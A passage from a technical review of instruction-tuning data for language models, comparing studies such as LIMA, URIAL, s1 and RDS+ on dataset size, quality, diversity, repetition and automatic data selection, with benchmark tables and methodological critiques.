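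Crowdworkers compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003. These figures include ties, so GPT-4 won 57% of the time. The crowdworkers also generally preferred LIMA's responses to those of the same base model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

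This last result bears most directly on dataset size, but the datasets also differed in other ways. Alpaca's responses were short and written by a language model, while LIMA's were written by people and heavily filtered. The test prompts may also have suited LIMA, since members of the research team wrote 230 of the 300. Other people wrote the training prompts, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge "significant contact" between the two groups of writers. In the team's own check of 50 LIMA responses, 25 were excellent and only six failed to do what the prompt asked. Of 20 responses to prompts unlike any in the training data, nine were excellent and four failed.

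### Diversity, quality and quantity tested separately

Zhou and colleagues also ran controlled experiments of a kind the Llama 2 paper lacks. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets, usually of 2,000 examples, because training a model of that size on fewer was less stable. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of five responses to each test prompt on a scale from 1 to 6.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the quantity, quality and diversity of training data separately. Grades for the model's responses stayed flat as the amount of filtered Stack Exchange data increased up to 16-fold. Training on filtered rather than unfiltered Stack Exchange answers raised the average grade by 0.5 points. To test diversity, the paper compared filtered Stack Exchange data with wikiHow articles, which also have good responses but only "how to" prompts. The Stack Exchange model got significantly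 higher grades.

Comparing two websites is a crude way to compare levels of diversity, as the researchers admit, because Stack Exchange and wikiHow also differ in subject matter, tone and length. Length bias probably doesn't explain the diversity result. A grader biased towards long responses should, if anything, have favoured the wikiHow model, which trained on responses more than three times as long. But the half-point gain from quality filtering may reflect length and layout as well as better content, because the filter removed answers under 1,200 characters and ChatGPT's grading instructions tied the top grade to headings, bullet points or numbered lists.

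People cite the quantity experiment most, but it supports a narrower claim than "more data doesn't help". All the added examples came from the same source and had passed the same filter, so they added more questions but no new kind of conversation. The grader scored helpfulness, not whether code or mathematics was correct. The result fits Meta's complaint about diversity, since millions of similar examples could be little more useful than the first few thousand. The experiment didn't test what happens when the extra examples cover something new.

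### What thirty conversations added

LIMA's 1,000 training examples were all single exchanges. The researchers were surprised that the model could still hold a conversation. But in six of ten test conversations, it failed to follow the user's request within three exchanges. They therefore wrote ten dialogues, adapted another 20 from Stack Exchange comments, and tuned the base model again on all 1,030 examples.

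The share of excellent responses in conversation rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures dropped from 15 in 42 turns to one in 46. Zhou and colleagues similarly added six examples with formatting constraints, because LIMA had trouble with requests that specified the parts of an answer. The model could then write a marketing plan under five required headings, although none of the six examples was a marketing plan.

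The change in the failure rate is too large to dismiss, even though the test covered only ten conversations and the researchers graded the turns themselves. Thirty examples of a missing form of conversation helped far more than thousands of extra Stack Exchange answers. This suggests that a small number of added examples can make up for the shortage of multi-turn conversations in datasets such as FLAN and Alpaca, at least when the base model is as large as this one.

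### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explained these results with the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later tuning teaches it only "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough, because the model only has to learn a style.

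The hypothesis predicts that a base model will behave like an assistant if it is shown the style by some means other than training. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested this with URIAL, a method that changes none of the model's parameters. URIAL puts a description of a good assistant and three example exchanges before every request, a little over 1,000 tokens in all. The example responses open by engaging with the question, give a detailed list where one is suitable, and end with a short summary.

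GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded responses to 1,000 prompts from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety. The table shows the average grades.

| Base model | Plain prompt | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the two stronger base models, putting three examples in the prompt worked slightly better than the developers' own tuning. The style of the examples seems to matter a lot. When Lin and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B plainly written examples and no description of an assistant, it scored only 3.18. The graders may have rewarded style too, since engagement and clarity were among the qualities they rated. Models prompted with URIAL remained weak at mathematics and coding, and Lin and colleagues accept that tuning may still be necessary for those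 tasks.

They also examined how tuning affects individual responses. Llama 2 7B Chat answered a question, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's token. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The tokens on which the models disagreed were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and disagreements became rarer as the answer went on.

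This is good evidence that tuning changes few choices, but those few can matter a great deal. In a 250-token response, the remaining 7.8% is about 20 choices, and one of them might be whether to answer the question or add another. At every step, the base model was continuing text that the chat model had written, so it never had to start a good answer or recover from a bad one. Most tokens in any fluent sentence are also easy to predict from the words before them, whichever model wrote it.

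### Where style and ability come apart

The main objection to LIMA is that its tests could detect little besides style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 mathematics problems from GSM's training set. The LIMA-tuned model solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the GSM-tuned model solved 46.5%. They then asked GPT-4o which model's answer was better, using LIMA's wording. GPT-4o chose the LIMA-tuned model's answer 84.4% of the time and the GSM-tuned model's 0.24% of the time.

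On mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly chose the model that was wrong far more often. Its preference did match accuracy on questions that need several facts combined, where the specialised model scored higher (36% against 21%) and also won more comparisons. But the mathematics result is reason enough not to read LIMA's win rates as a measure of ability.

To find out what further training was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues next tuned Llama 3 on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full GSM training set, and had GPT-4o label each wrong answer for faults in format, reasoning and arithmetic. Format errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling with more examples. They argue that the hypothesis is right about style but oversimplifies everything else.

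A defender could reply that the model already had the ability and that the extra examples only made it easier to reach. That reply is hard to test while nobody has defined "knowledge" or "superficial". In February 2026, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offered a definition based on program length. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, they define

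$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The program might contain a prompt, training examples or a small set of new parameters. These all count towards its length, but the model itself does not. The hypothesis is then that many tasks are very hard to program from scratch but need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

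By this measure, some abilities take very little information to bring out. The base models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM problems unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much data as a short paragraph of text, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. The best scores could require far larger programs. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, reached its highest GSM score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model. For following precise instructions, each model reached its best score with a program of just over a megabyte.

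Both sides were partly right, since a little information can produce most of a strong base model's improvement, but the rest may take much more. The definition doesn't specify where "superficial" ends, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no cut-off for a short program or a high score. The program lengths they report are also upper limits, since nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

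The amount of instruction tuning needed also depends on the training that follows it. In November 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* reported that a minimal amount of instruction tuning, covering only the form of an answer, was enough to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which then improved its reasoning. The experiments used only OLMo 2 1B, a very small model, and tasks whose answers a program can check.

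### Abilities that keep improving

In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) measured how three abilities grow with the amount of training data. They fine-tuned LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on mathematics problems, ShareGPT conversations or Code Alpaca, using from 1/256 to all of each dataset.

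General chat ability, measured by MT-Bench, appeared with around 1,000 ShareGPT examples and improved only slowly after that. This agrees with LIMA, although MT-Bench also relies on a model judge. Mathematics scores kept improving with more data at every model size. Coding scores were erratic in the two smaller models, but in the largest they rose by a roughly constant amount each time the data grew by the same factor. Dong and colleagues suspected that Code Alpaca's exercises differ too much from the coding test for a small model to apply what it learns from them.

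Raghavendra and colleagues also found that scores rose steadily with more data, using newer models and up to about 10,000 examples per task. Scores in mathematics, coding, multi-step questions and precise instruction following all fitted a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $P$ is the score and $D$ the number of examples, though the fit was less regular for instruction following. If $b$ is 8, for instance, doubling the data multiplies the score by $2^{1/8}$, or about 1.09, so 40% becomes about 44%. Ten times the data would raise it from 40% to about 53%. The power law can't hold indefinitely, because a score can't exceed 100%.

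*The Free-Recipe Limit* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, also found that more data helps in mathematics. Across 761 training runs with 12 base models on competition problems, each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points. If that rate held, a sixteenfold increase would add 18 or 19 points, whereas LIMA's sixteenfold increase had added nothing to helpfulness. Changing the order in which the models met different skills made no reliable difference. The largest effect of order was 6.2 points, but it shrank to 1.0 in one repeat and reversed to −1.5 in another. Many comparisons of instruction datasets rely on differences smaller than 6.2 points, often between single runs.

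Since abilities need different amounts of data, a developer has to know whether training on one harms another. When Dong and colleagues mixed their three datasets, the mixture improved every ability if there was little data of each kind, perhaps because a model learns something about answering requests from any example. With the full datasets, the 7-billion-parameter model did worse at each ability than a model trained on that ability alone. The amounts of data mattered more than the proportions. Adding large quantities of mathematics and code to a fixed set of conversations barely changed the MT-Bench score, even with only about 1,500 conversations, so a developer can keep a LIMA-sized chat set and add data for the abilities that still benefit.

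### A thousand examples of long reasoning

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied LIMA's idea to mathematics in *s1*, although the evidence above suggests it should fail there. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had a Gemini model write out its reasoning and answer for each. They discarded badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could solve. They then selected 1,000 of the remaining 24,496 by repeatedly picking one of 50 subject areas at random and taking a question from it, favouring questions with long reasoning.

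Tuning Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 processors. Its score on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score reached 56.7% when the researchers also lengthened the model's reasoning by inserting the word "Wait" where it would have stopped. Without that technique, its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 49.0% to 56.6%.

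Muennighoff and colleagues also compared their selection method with other ways of choosing examples from the same pool. They scored every model with a limit on thinking time, which makes it give a final answer.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chosen at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 chosen for diversity alone | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 chosen by all criteria | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
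| All 59,029 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Training on the selected 1,000 examples worked about as well as training on the full pool and took 7 hours of processor time instead of 394. But AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap between the selected and random sets is four problems. The 95% interval for the full pool's score relative to the selected set's runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better. On GPQA, which has 198 questions, no other set's score is statistically distinguishable from the selected set's.

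A larger dataset can still produce better results than 1,000 examples. DeepSeek tuned a Qwen model of the same size as s1 on 800,000 examples, and it scored 72.6% on AIME, compared with s1's best score of 56.7%. The two datasets also differ in the source of their reasoning, and Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 better examples could close the gap.

They suggest that the model had already seen a great deal of reasoning in pretraining and that their examples activated it. The starting model had also been through instruction tuning, like the Qwen model in the OpenThoughts experiments. An automatic grader found only 53.6% of the answers in the training set correct, which supports their explanation, because much of the benefit must then have come from how the examples worked through problems.

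*LIMO: Less is More for Reasoning* (2025) took the same approach with another small, curated set. Neither project shows that an arbitrary small set would work. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, credit both with showing that carefully chosen examples can bring out reasoning, but warn that adding examples without controlling their quality can make the model considerably worse.

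### Repeating examples or adding new ones

LIMA's developers made up to 15 passes over their data, and LIMO's made 15. A study of dataset size can therefore unintentionally measure the effect of repetition too. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fixed training at 51,200 steps, with one example per step, and used either many examples once or fewer examples repeatedly. The examples were long reasoning responses, and the table gives average accuracy on GPQA and two years of AIME.

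| Examples | Passes | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 25,600 | 2 | 22.6 | 18.9 | 16.2 |
| 12,800 | 4 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 800 | 64 | 38.9 | 34.4 | 18.7 |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

With the same amount of computation, every model did better after seeing 400 examples 128 times than after seeing 51,200 examples once. The researchers had chosen each model's learning rate to suit a single pass, so the design didn't favour repetition. The gains stopped at about the point where a model could predict nearly every token of its training responses, and the smallest model got much worse after that. Loss on held-out examples rose throughout, as perplexity had for LIMA, so by that measure the models were badly overfitted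 even while their results were improving.

Part of the apparent improvement in reasoning comes from models learning to finish their responses. Olmo completed 24% of its responses after a single pass, compared with about 89% after 32. The incomplete responses reached the 30,000-token limit, and a response with no final answer scores zero. Kopiczko and colleagues say they can't fully explain the rest of the improvement.

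The table compares ways of using a fixed amount of computation, so it doesn't show that new examples are useless. In a second experiment, the researchers trained Olmo on mathematics solutions written by Qwen models of two sizes, and more examples helped substantially only when the solutions were good. With 16 passes each time, going from 400 to 1,600 examples raised the average score from 26.1 to 35.5 when the 8-billion-parameter model had written the solutions, but only from 20.6 to 20.8 when the 0.6-billion-parameter model had written them.

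Good examples didn't need correct answers. Kopiczko and colleagues split the larger model's solutions by whether the final answer was right, and the wrong ones trained an equally good model. After 16 passes over 400 examples, Olmo scored 29.3% on GPQA with the wrong solutions and 23.4% with the right ones, and its AIME scores were close. The researchers suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems. This may not hold for ordinary chat data, where a response may be little more than its answer.

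### Scaling up against LIMA's advice

Bari, Alnumay and colleagues (2024) had read LIMA but chose to use far more examples in *ALLaM*, which describes a family of Arabic and English models from Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority. They assembled 12 million instruction examples, half in each language, because they expected a larger set to bring out more varied abilities. They wanted the models to handle subjects such as Arabic linguistics, religion and regional history, a much broader goal than LIMA's.

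They then cut the set in half. They removed duplicates, poor machine translations and other weak examples, and also checked length and the variety of questions. The average prompt shrank from 147 words to 61, while the average response grew from 97 to 136. They tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on each version. The model tuned on the smaller set scored within a point of the other on five of six benchmark results, and 3.1 points lower on ACVA, a test of Arabic cultural knowledge.

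Bari and colleagues showed that they could do without 6 million examples, which they take as clear proof of the value of filtering. But they didn't try removing 6 million at random, which might have harmed the model no more. They also didn't train on a few thousand examples, so they never tested their reason for rejecting LIMA's advice. The benchmarks measure little about conversation, and the tuned models were still terse until the developers trained them further on preferences. Over many rounds of training, they found that bad examples, such as empty responses, could noticeably harm the model even when they made up only 1% of the data, which in a set of 6 million is 60,000 examples to find.

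## Selecting data from pools of millions

Nobody can read six million examples, so a developer with a large mixed pool needs an automatic way to find the bad ones. Researchers have usually tested selection methods by choosing about 10,000 examples from pools of 100,000 or 200,000. Some still use smaller pools, such as the 52,000 to 100,000 examples in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026). Three critical studies have compared popular methods with random selection. Two of them used pools of about a million examples or more, closer in size to the one Meta's team had.

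### Six methods against five random draws

Xia and colleagues selected from OpenHermes 2.5, with about a million examples, and from 440,000 English conversations in WildChat. They tested only self-scoring methods, which need no stronger chatbot, because paying one to grade a million examples would cost too much. Four of the methods rank examples by some notion of quality:

- IFD
- LESS, which looks for examples whose effect on the model resembles that of some sample queries
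- SelectIT, in which the model rates each example and confident ratings count for more
- cross-entropy, which takes the examples with the highest loss

The other two methods select for diversity. DiverseEvol repeatedly adds the examples furthest from those it has already selected, and ZIP selects text that compresses poorly, because repetitive text compresses well.

The researchers tuned Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B on each method's selection of 10,000 examples. They also made five separate random draws, which shows how much results vary by chance. The table gives average scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge and following precise instructions.

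| Selection | OpenHermes, Qwen2 | OpenHermes, Llama 3 | WildChat, Qwen2 | WildChat, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (worst to best) | 57.0–59.3 | 51.6–54.0 | 58.5–59.6 | 52.8–54.4 |
| LESS | 55.5 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
| ZIP | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
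| Longest examples by cluster | 58.2 | 56.2 | 58.6 | 55.5 |
| All data | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.7 | 54.6 |

Of the six methods' 24 results, five were better than the best random draw, each by less than a point, and ten were worse than the worst draw. Xia and colleagues also ran a significance test and found that no method did significantly better than random selection. That test adds little, because it compared scores across benchmarks. Those scores differ by tens of points from one benchmark to another, so the test was unlikely to detect a gain of one or two points.

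They conclude that diversity matters more than quality at this scale. They tested this by sorting OpenHermes into clusters and taking the highest-scoring examples from each rather than from the whole pool. With cross-entropy as the quality score, this raised Llama's average from 47.6 to 52.5 and Qwen's from 54.0 to 57.2. Most of Qwen's original deficit against random selection had come from GSM, where it scored 55.0 instead of 82 or 83. Clustering raised that score to 81.1. Averages for the other three quality methods changed much less, and in two cases fell slightly. Even with clustering, no quality method beat the average random draw. The experiment therefore shows that narrow selection does harm, but it doesn't show that diverse selection beats random selection, which is already about as diverse as the pool.

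Taking the longest examples from each cluster worked best for Llama and made little difference for Qwen. One likely reason is that the budget was set by number of examples, so longer examples gave the model more text to learn from.

The study was somewhat unfair to two methods. LESS needs queries from a target task, but Xia and colleagues gave it 1,000 random examples from the pool, so it selected data that resembled the pool. They also simplified DiverseEvol, because the original calculation would have needed more than a terabyte of memory. Even the simplified version took five to seven days on eight processors, and ZIP took about a week to choose 50,000 examples.

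### Small pools, and the cost of choosing

Pool size can't be the only problem, because Diddee and Ippolito found similar failures in pools of 15,000 to 196,000 examples in *Chasing Random*. They applied four selection methods (ChatGPT's grades, IFD, DEITA and taking the longest responses) to Dolly, Alpaca, a reduced FLAN and a set of rewritten prompts called Evol. They set the number of examples selected to several values between 1,000 and 10,000, for a total of more than 60 configurations, all using LLaMA 7B.

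On AlpacaEval with the length correction, only DEITA consistently beat random selection. The ranking of the other methods changed with the number of examples selected. IFD was the best way to choose 5,000 examples from Dolly and the worst way to choose 10,000, so a small trial would have led a developer to pick the wrong method for the larger set.

The ranking also depended on the test. Win rates on AlpacaEval had almost no relation to scores on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, and at the largest budget the relation was close to negative. Han and Huang also found that IFD beat DEITA on AlpacaEval but trailed it on BBH. Some differences were also tiny. In Diddee and Ippolito's trials with 1,000 examples, models trained with three of the methods all scored between 34.3% and 35.4% on MMLU.

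Diddee and Ippolito also drew random samples from only the examples that every method had rejected. Models trained on these samples did worse than the others in most of the comparisons. The methods could evidently identify some useful examples, but an ordinary random sample already includes some of them.

Selection can also cost more than it saves. At the rental prices Diddee and Ippolito used, training on all of Alpaca cost $15.60, while scoring it cost $12.66 with ChatGPT, $33.80 with DEITA and $111.15 with IFD. Training on all of the larger Evol set cost $216, while scoring it cost $130 with DEITA and $427 with IFD. A developer who trains many models on the same data could spread the scoring cost across them.

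### Choosing from 5.8 million examples

The largest test is *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, by Ivison, Zhang and colleagues. Its main pool contains every example from the sources of Tulu 2, an open instruction dataset, with exact duplicates removed. Of the 5.8 million examples, 71% come from Open Orca, 23% from FLAN, and less than 2% from ShareGPT.

The researchers chose 10,000 examples from the whole pool and another 10,000 from a random subset of 200,000, then tuned Llama 2 7B for two passes. The table shows the average score over seven tests, including MMLU, GSM, AlpacaEval and SQuAD, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages.

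| Selection | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced by source | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middling perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run |
| Similarity, NV-Embed | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Similarity, GTR | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

IFD and both perplexity methods did worse than random selection, and they did worse still with more data to choose from. RDS+, a similarity method, improved by four points.

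The simplest change in the table is balancing, which draws equal numbers of examples from each source until the smaller sources run out. Without scoring any examples, it raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 18.4% to 33.2% in the 200,000-example pool and from 15.1% to 29.0% in the full pool. This is direct evidence that a dominant source can weaken a chat model. The overall average rose by only about a point or less because some other scores fell, including SQuAD's.

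Balancing the sources improves a test score only if the test doesn't depend on the largest source. Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 939,000 examples from Tulu 3's sources. More than half of that pool comes from one collection of math problems. Balancing raised the coding score from 76.4 to 87.2 but lowered the score on GSM, a math test, from 81.2 to 76.0. The average barely changed (74.6 and 74.7).

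### Why the highest scores get worse

When the number of examples to select is fixed, selection becomes more extreme as the pool grows. Selecting the top 10,000 examples means taking the top 5% of a pool of 200,000, but the top 0.17% of a pool of 5.8 million.

Suppose one example in a thousand has a mismatched prompt and response, and that this fault gives it a very high score. The smaller pool contains 200 such examples, which can fill at most 2% of the training set, while the larger pool contains 5,800, enough to fill more than half. In a random sample, they would make up about 0.1% regardless of the pool's size.

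Ordinary noise in the scores has a milder effect. If each score equals the true value plus a random error, the highest scores will tend to have lucky errors. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), a paper on a different kind of selection, uses a standard bound for this. If the errors have a spread of $s$, the best of $K$ scores overstates its true value on average by at most

$$s\sqrt{2\ln K}$$

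This is $4.9s$ for 200,000 candidates and $5.6s$ for 5.8 million, so it grows very slowly with pool size. This noise makes selection work less well than expected, but it wouldn't normally make a larger pool worse than a smaller one. For that to happen, the examples with extreme scores have to differ in kind from the rest.

In the Tulu 2 pool, selecting by either perplexity or IFD in effect meant selecting a source. Choosing the highest perplexity favours FLAN, probably because a one-word answer can have a very high average loss, and the resulting model won 2.5% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. Choosing by IFD favours ShareGPT, and the resulting model won 44.6% of comparisons but scored only about 47 on SQuAD, where random selection scored about 84. Choosing examples of middling perplexity avoids the extremes, and that method lost only half a point in the larger pool.

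*Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) found something similar in pretraining data. Training on the text with the highest quality scores produced the worst model, and sampling from a wider range of scores gave better results. The paper attributes this to the unusual similarity of the top-scored texts.

Small differences in a formula can also reverse what a method selects. Xia and colleagues' cross-entropy method summed the loss over all the tokens in an example, so it favoured long responses. Perplexity averages the loss, so it doesn't grow with length in the same way.

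### How RDS+ works

RDS+ scores each example by how closely it resembles a few samples of the task the model should learn, rather than by its quality.

First, an untuned language model, normally the one to be trained, reads each example in the pool. For every token, the model's last layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. RDS+ combines these into one embedding for the whole example by taking a weighted average. If the example has $L$ tokens with hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_L$, its embedding is

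$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1+2+\dots+L}$$

With three tokens, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Later tokens get more weight because the model reads from left to right, so their hidden states reflect more of the text.

Next, RDS+ embeds the sample queries, which include both prompts and responses, in the same way. It then calculates the cosine similarity between every query and every example in the pool.

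Finally, the method goes through the queries in turn, selecting the most similar remaining example for each, and repeats this for as many rounds as the budget allows. This round-robin procedure prevents a few queries with many close matches from filling the whole set. When there are several target tasks, the method cycles through the tasks instead, and an example's score for a task is its highest similarity to any of that task's queries. Ivison and colleagues also tried averaging the scores over all tasks, which lowered the average result from 50.9 to 47.9. GSM's queries had consistently higher similarities than AlpacaEval's, so the averages favoured mathematics.

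In the smaller pool, selecting data based on whole examples gave an average of 46.4, compared with 45.1 for responses alone and 43.2 for prompts alone. Methods that use only prompts therefore probably discard useful information.

### The advantage of knowing the test

RDS+ has an advantage over random selection, IFD and perplexity because it selects data using sample queries for each test. For GSM, the queries are the eight worked examples that also appear in the test's standard prompt. For AlpacaEval, they are 50 of its prompts, which the researchers left out of the test. The 50.5 average also comes from seven models, each trained on 10,000 examples chosen for one test.

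This helped most where the pool held relevant examples that random selection rarely found. GSM rose from 17.4 with random selection to 33.9 and AlpacaEval from 15.1 to 53.5, while MMLU barely changed (46.9 and 47.5). The NV-Embed method had the same queries but averaged only 41.6, so results depend on how a method represents the examples as well as on knowing the test.

A chat assistant has to handle many tasks with one set of parameters, so the researchers also chose single training sets of 326,000 examples for all seven tests. RDS+ averaged 50.9, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection and 35.7 for IFD. It still averaged 50.4 when they replaced queries from the tests with prompts from Arena-Hard, the set of difficult user requests. On the Tulu 3 pool, Arena-Hard queries gave the best AlpacaEval result (84.5%) but an average of 67.3, well below random selection's 74.7. The average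 was low because scores for SQuAD and multilingual questions collapsed, since a method that matches queries closely will neglect whatever the queries leave out.

RDS+ also has to process the entire pool, even to select a few examples. The researchers estimate that scoring an example takes a sixth as much computation as training on it twice. Choosing 10,000 examples from 5.8 million therefore takes about 97 times as much computation as training on them twice. For 326,000 examples, the ratio falls to about three. When both methods used the same total computation, RDS+ beat random selection only once it selected roughly that many examples. A model trained on its 326,000 examples scored within 0.1 points of one trained on the whole pool and took less than a quarter of the total computation. With more than a million examples, RDS+ produced a better model than training on the whole pool did.

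### Separating the representation from the algorithm

Similarity methods differ in how they represent examples and how they choose among them. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues varied these separately in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (February 2026). They selected 500 to 10,000 examples from the roughly 198,000 in the Tulu 2 pool, mostly for Llama 2 7B.

They compared RDS+'s hidden states and an ordinary embedding model with LESS, which represents an example by its effect on training. LESS first trains the model briefly on 10,000 random examples, adjusting only a small set of added parameters, and saves four versions along the way. At each version $t$, it calculates the gradient of the loss on a query $q$, written $g_t(q)$, and the change that training on a candidate $z$ would make, $u_t(z)$. It compresses both to 8,192 numbers and adds up their similarities:

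$$\text{Inf}(q,z) = \sum_{t} \bar\eta_t \cos\big(g_t(q),\,u_t(z)\big)$$

Here $\bar\eta_t$ is the average learning rate at that stage. A high score means that training on the candidate's response would also make the query's response more likely. These gradients take so much compute that Ivison and colleagues couldn't run LESS on 5.8 million examples.

To test the representations, Nayak and colleagues sorted the pool into ten bands by distance from the queries and trained a model on 500 examples from each. LESS was the only representation for which the loss on the queries rose steadily with distance. But a lower loss didn't always mean a better score. In the closest band, the ordinary embeddings had a much higher loss than LESS but did better on four of the five tests. This is a reason for caution about the claim in *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) that a good selection method can be worth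 as much as doubling the number of examples, because the paper measured the improvement by loss.

At small budgets, LESS with round-robin selection usually gave the best results, although RDS+ did better on GSM. The gains shrank as the budget grew, and random selection often did as well. Methods that used optimal transport to match the queries as a group did somewhat better at the larger budgets. The worst algorithm ranked each candidate by its similarity to the nearest query and took the highest-ranked, which probably left some queries with no matches.

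Targeted selection gains less over random selection as the budget grows because a large random sample will contain some examples relevant to the target task, while a small one may contain none. The targeted method also runs out of close matches and has to take more distant ones. Nayak and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, an upper bound on the advantage of targeted selection falls as the budget rises. Ivison and colleagues' results are consistent with this. RDS+ led balanced random selection by 9.4 points with 10,000 examples and 3.4 with 326,000, though the first figure comes from separate models for each test.

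When Nayak and colleagues switched to a newer pool, Dolci Instruct, the ordinary embeddings and RDS+ matched or beat LESS on the tests, and no algorithm had a consistent advantage. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) cut the computation needed for targeted selection by 69% compared with LESS. In one comparison, a model trained on the data it selected scored 55.6 on MMLU, against 54.3 for random selection and 53.3 for the full pool.

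### Searching over whole recipes

Developers who prepare data by hand usually filter it, remove duplicates, adjust the mixture and then test the result, rather than apply a single score. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) describes AutoSelection, a system that automates this process. It searches over recipes, which are ordered lists of operations such as "keep the examples most relevant to the tests, then remove near-duplicates".

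AutoSelection can train and test up to 15 models. The first three use recipes that keep a small, a medium and a large share of the pool. A language model then suggests edits to the best recipe so far, such as adding a step or changing a threshold. The system applies five edited recipes to the pool, estimates which resulting dataset is most promising, and trains a model on that one. If four models in a row bring no improvement, it starts again from a different recipe.

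The pool held 90,000 examples, drawn equally from OpenHermes 2.5, Alpaca and a mixture that LESS's developers had used. The table gives averages over GPQA, GSM, BBH and MMLU.

| Selection | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 17.9 | 38.8 | 45.4 |
| Random examples | 18.8 | 39.4 | 45.0 |
| IFD alone | 15.0 | 31.9 | 31.3 |
| Best other method | 18.8 | 40.5 | 46.2 |
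| AutoSelection | 19.7 | 42.2 | 49.1 |

Random selection was the best of the other methods for the smallest model. One of the winning recipes, for Qwen 1.5B, first kept examples with a varied vocabulary, then kept those most relevant to the tests, removed near-duplicates and sampled at random from the rest. Swapping the first two steps lowered the average from 41.6 to 40.7 over three repeats, so the order may matter, but the difference is small.

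The search used the same four benchmarks that appear in the results, and keeping the best of 15 noisy scores favours lucky ones. Two graph-reasoning tests that played no part in the search are a fairer check. On these, AutoSelection came first with Qwen 1.5B, essentially tied for first with Qwen 3B, and did worse than training on all the data with Llama. The gains transfer only partly to new tasks. No one has shown that the method works on millions of examples, where each trial would take far more compute.

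### Why hand curation can still work

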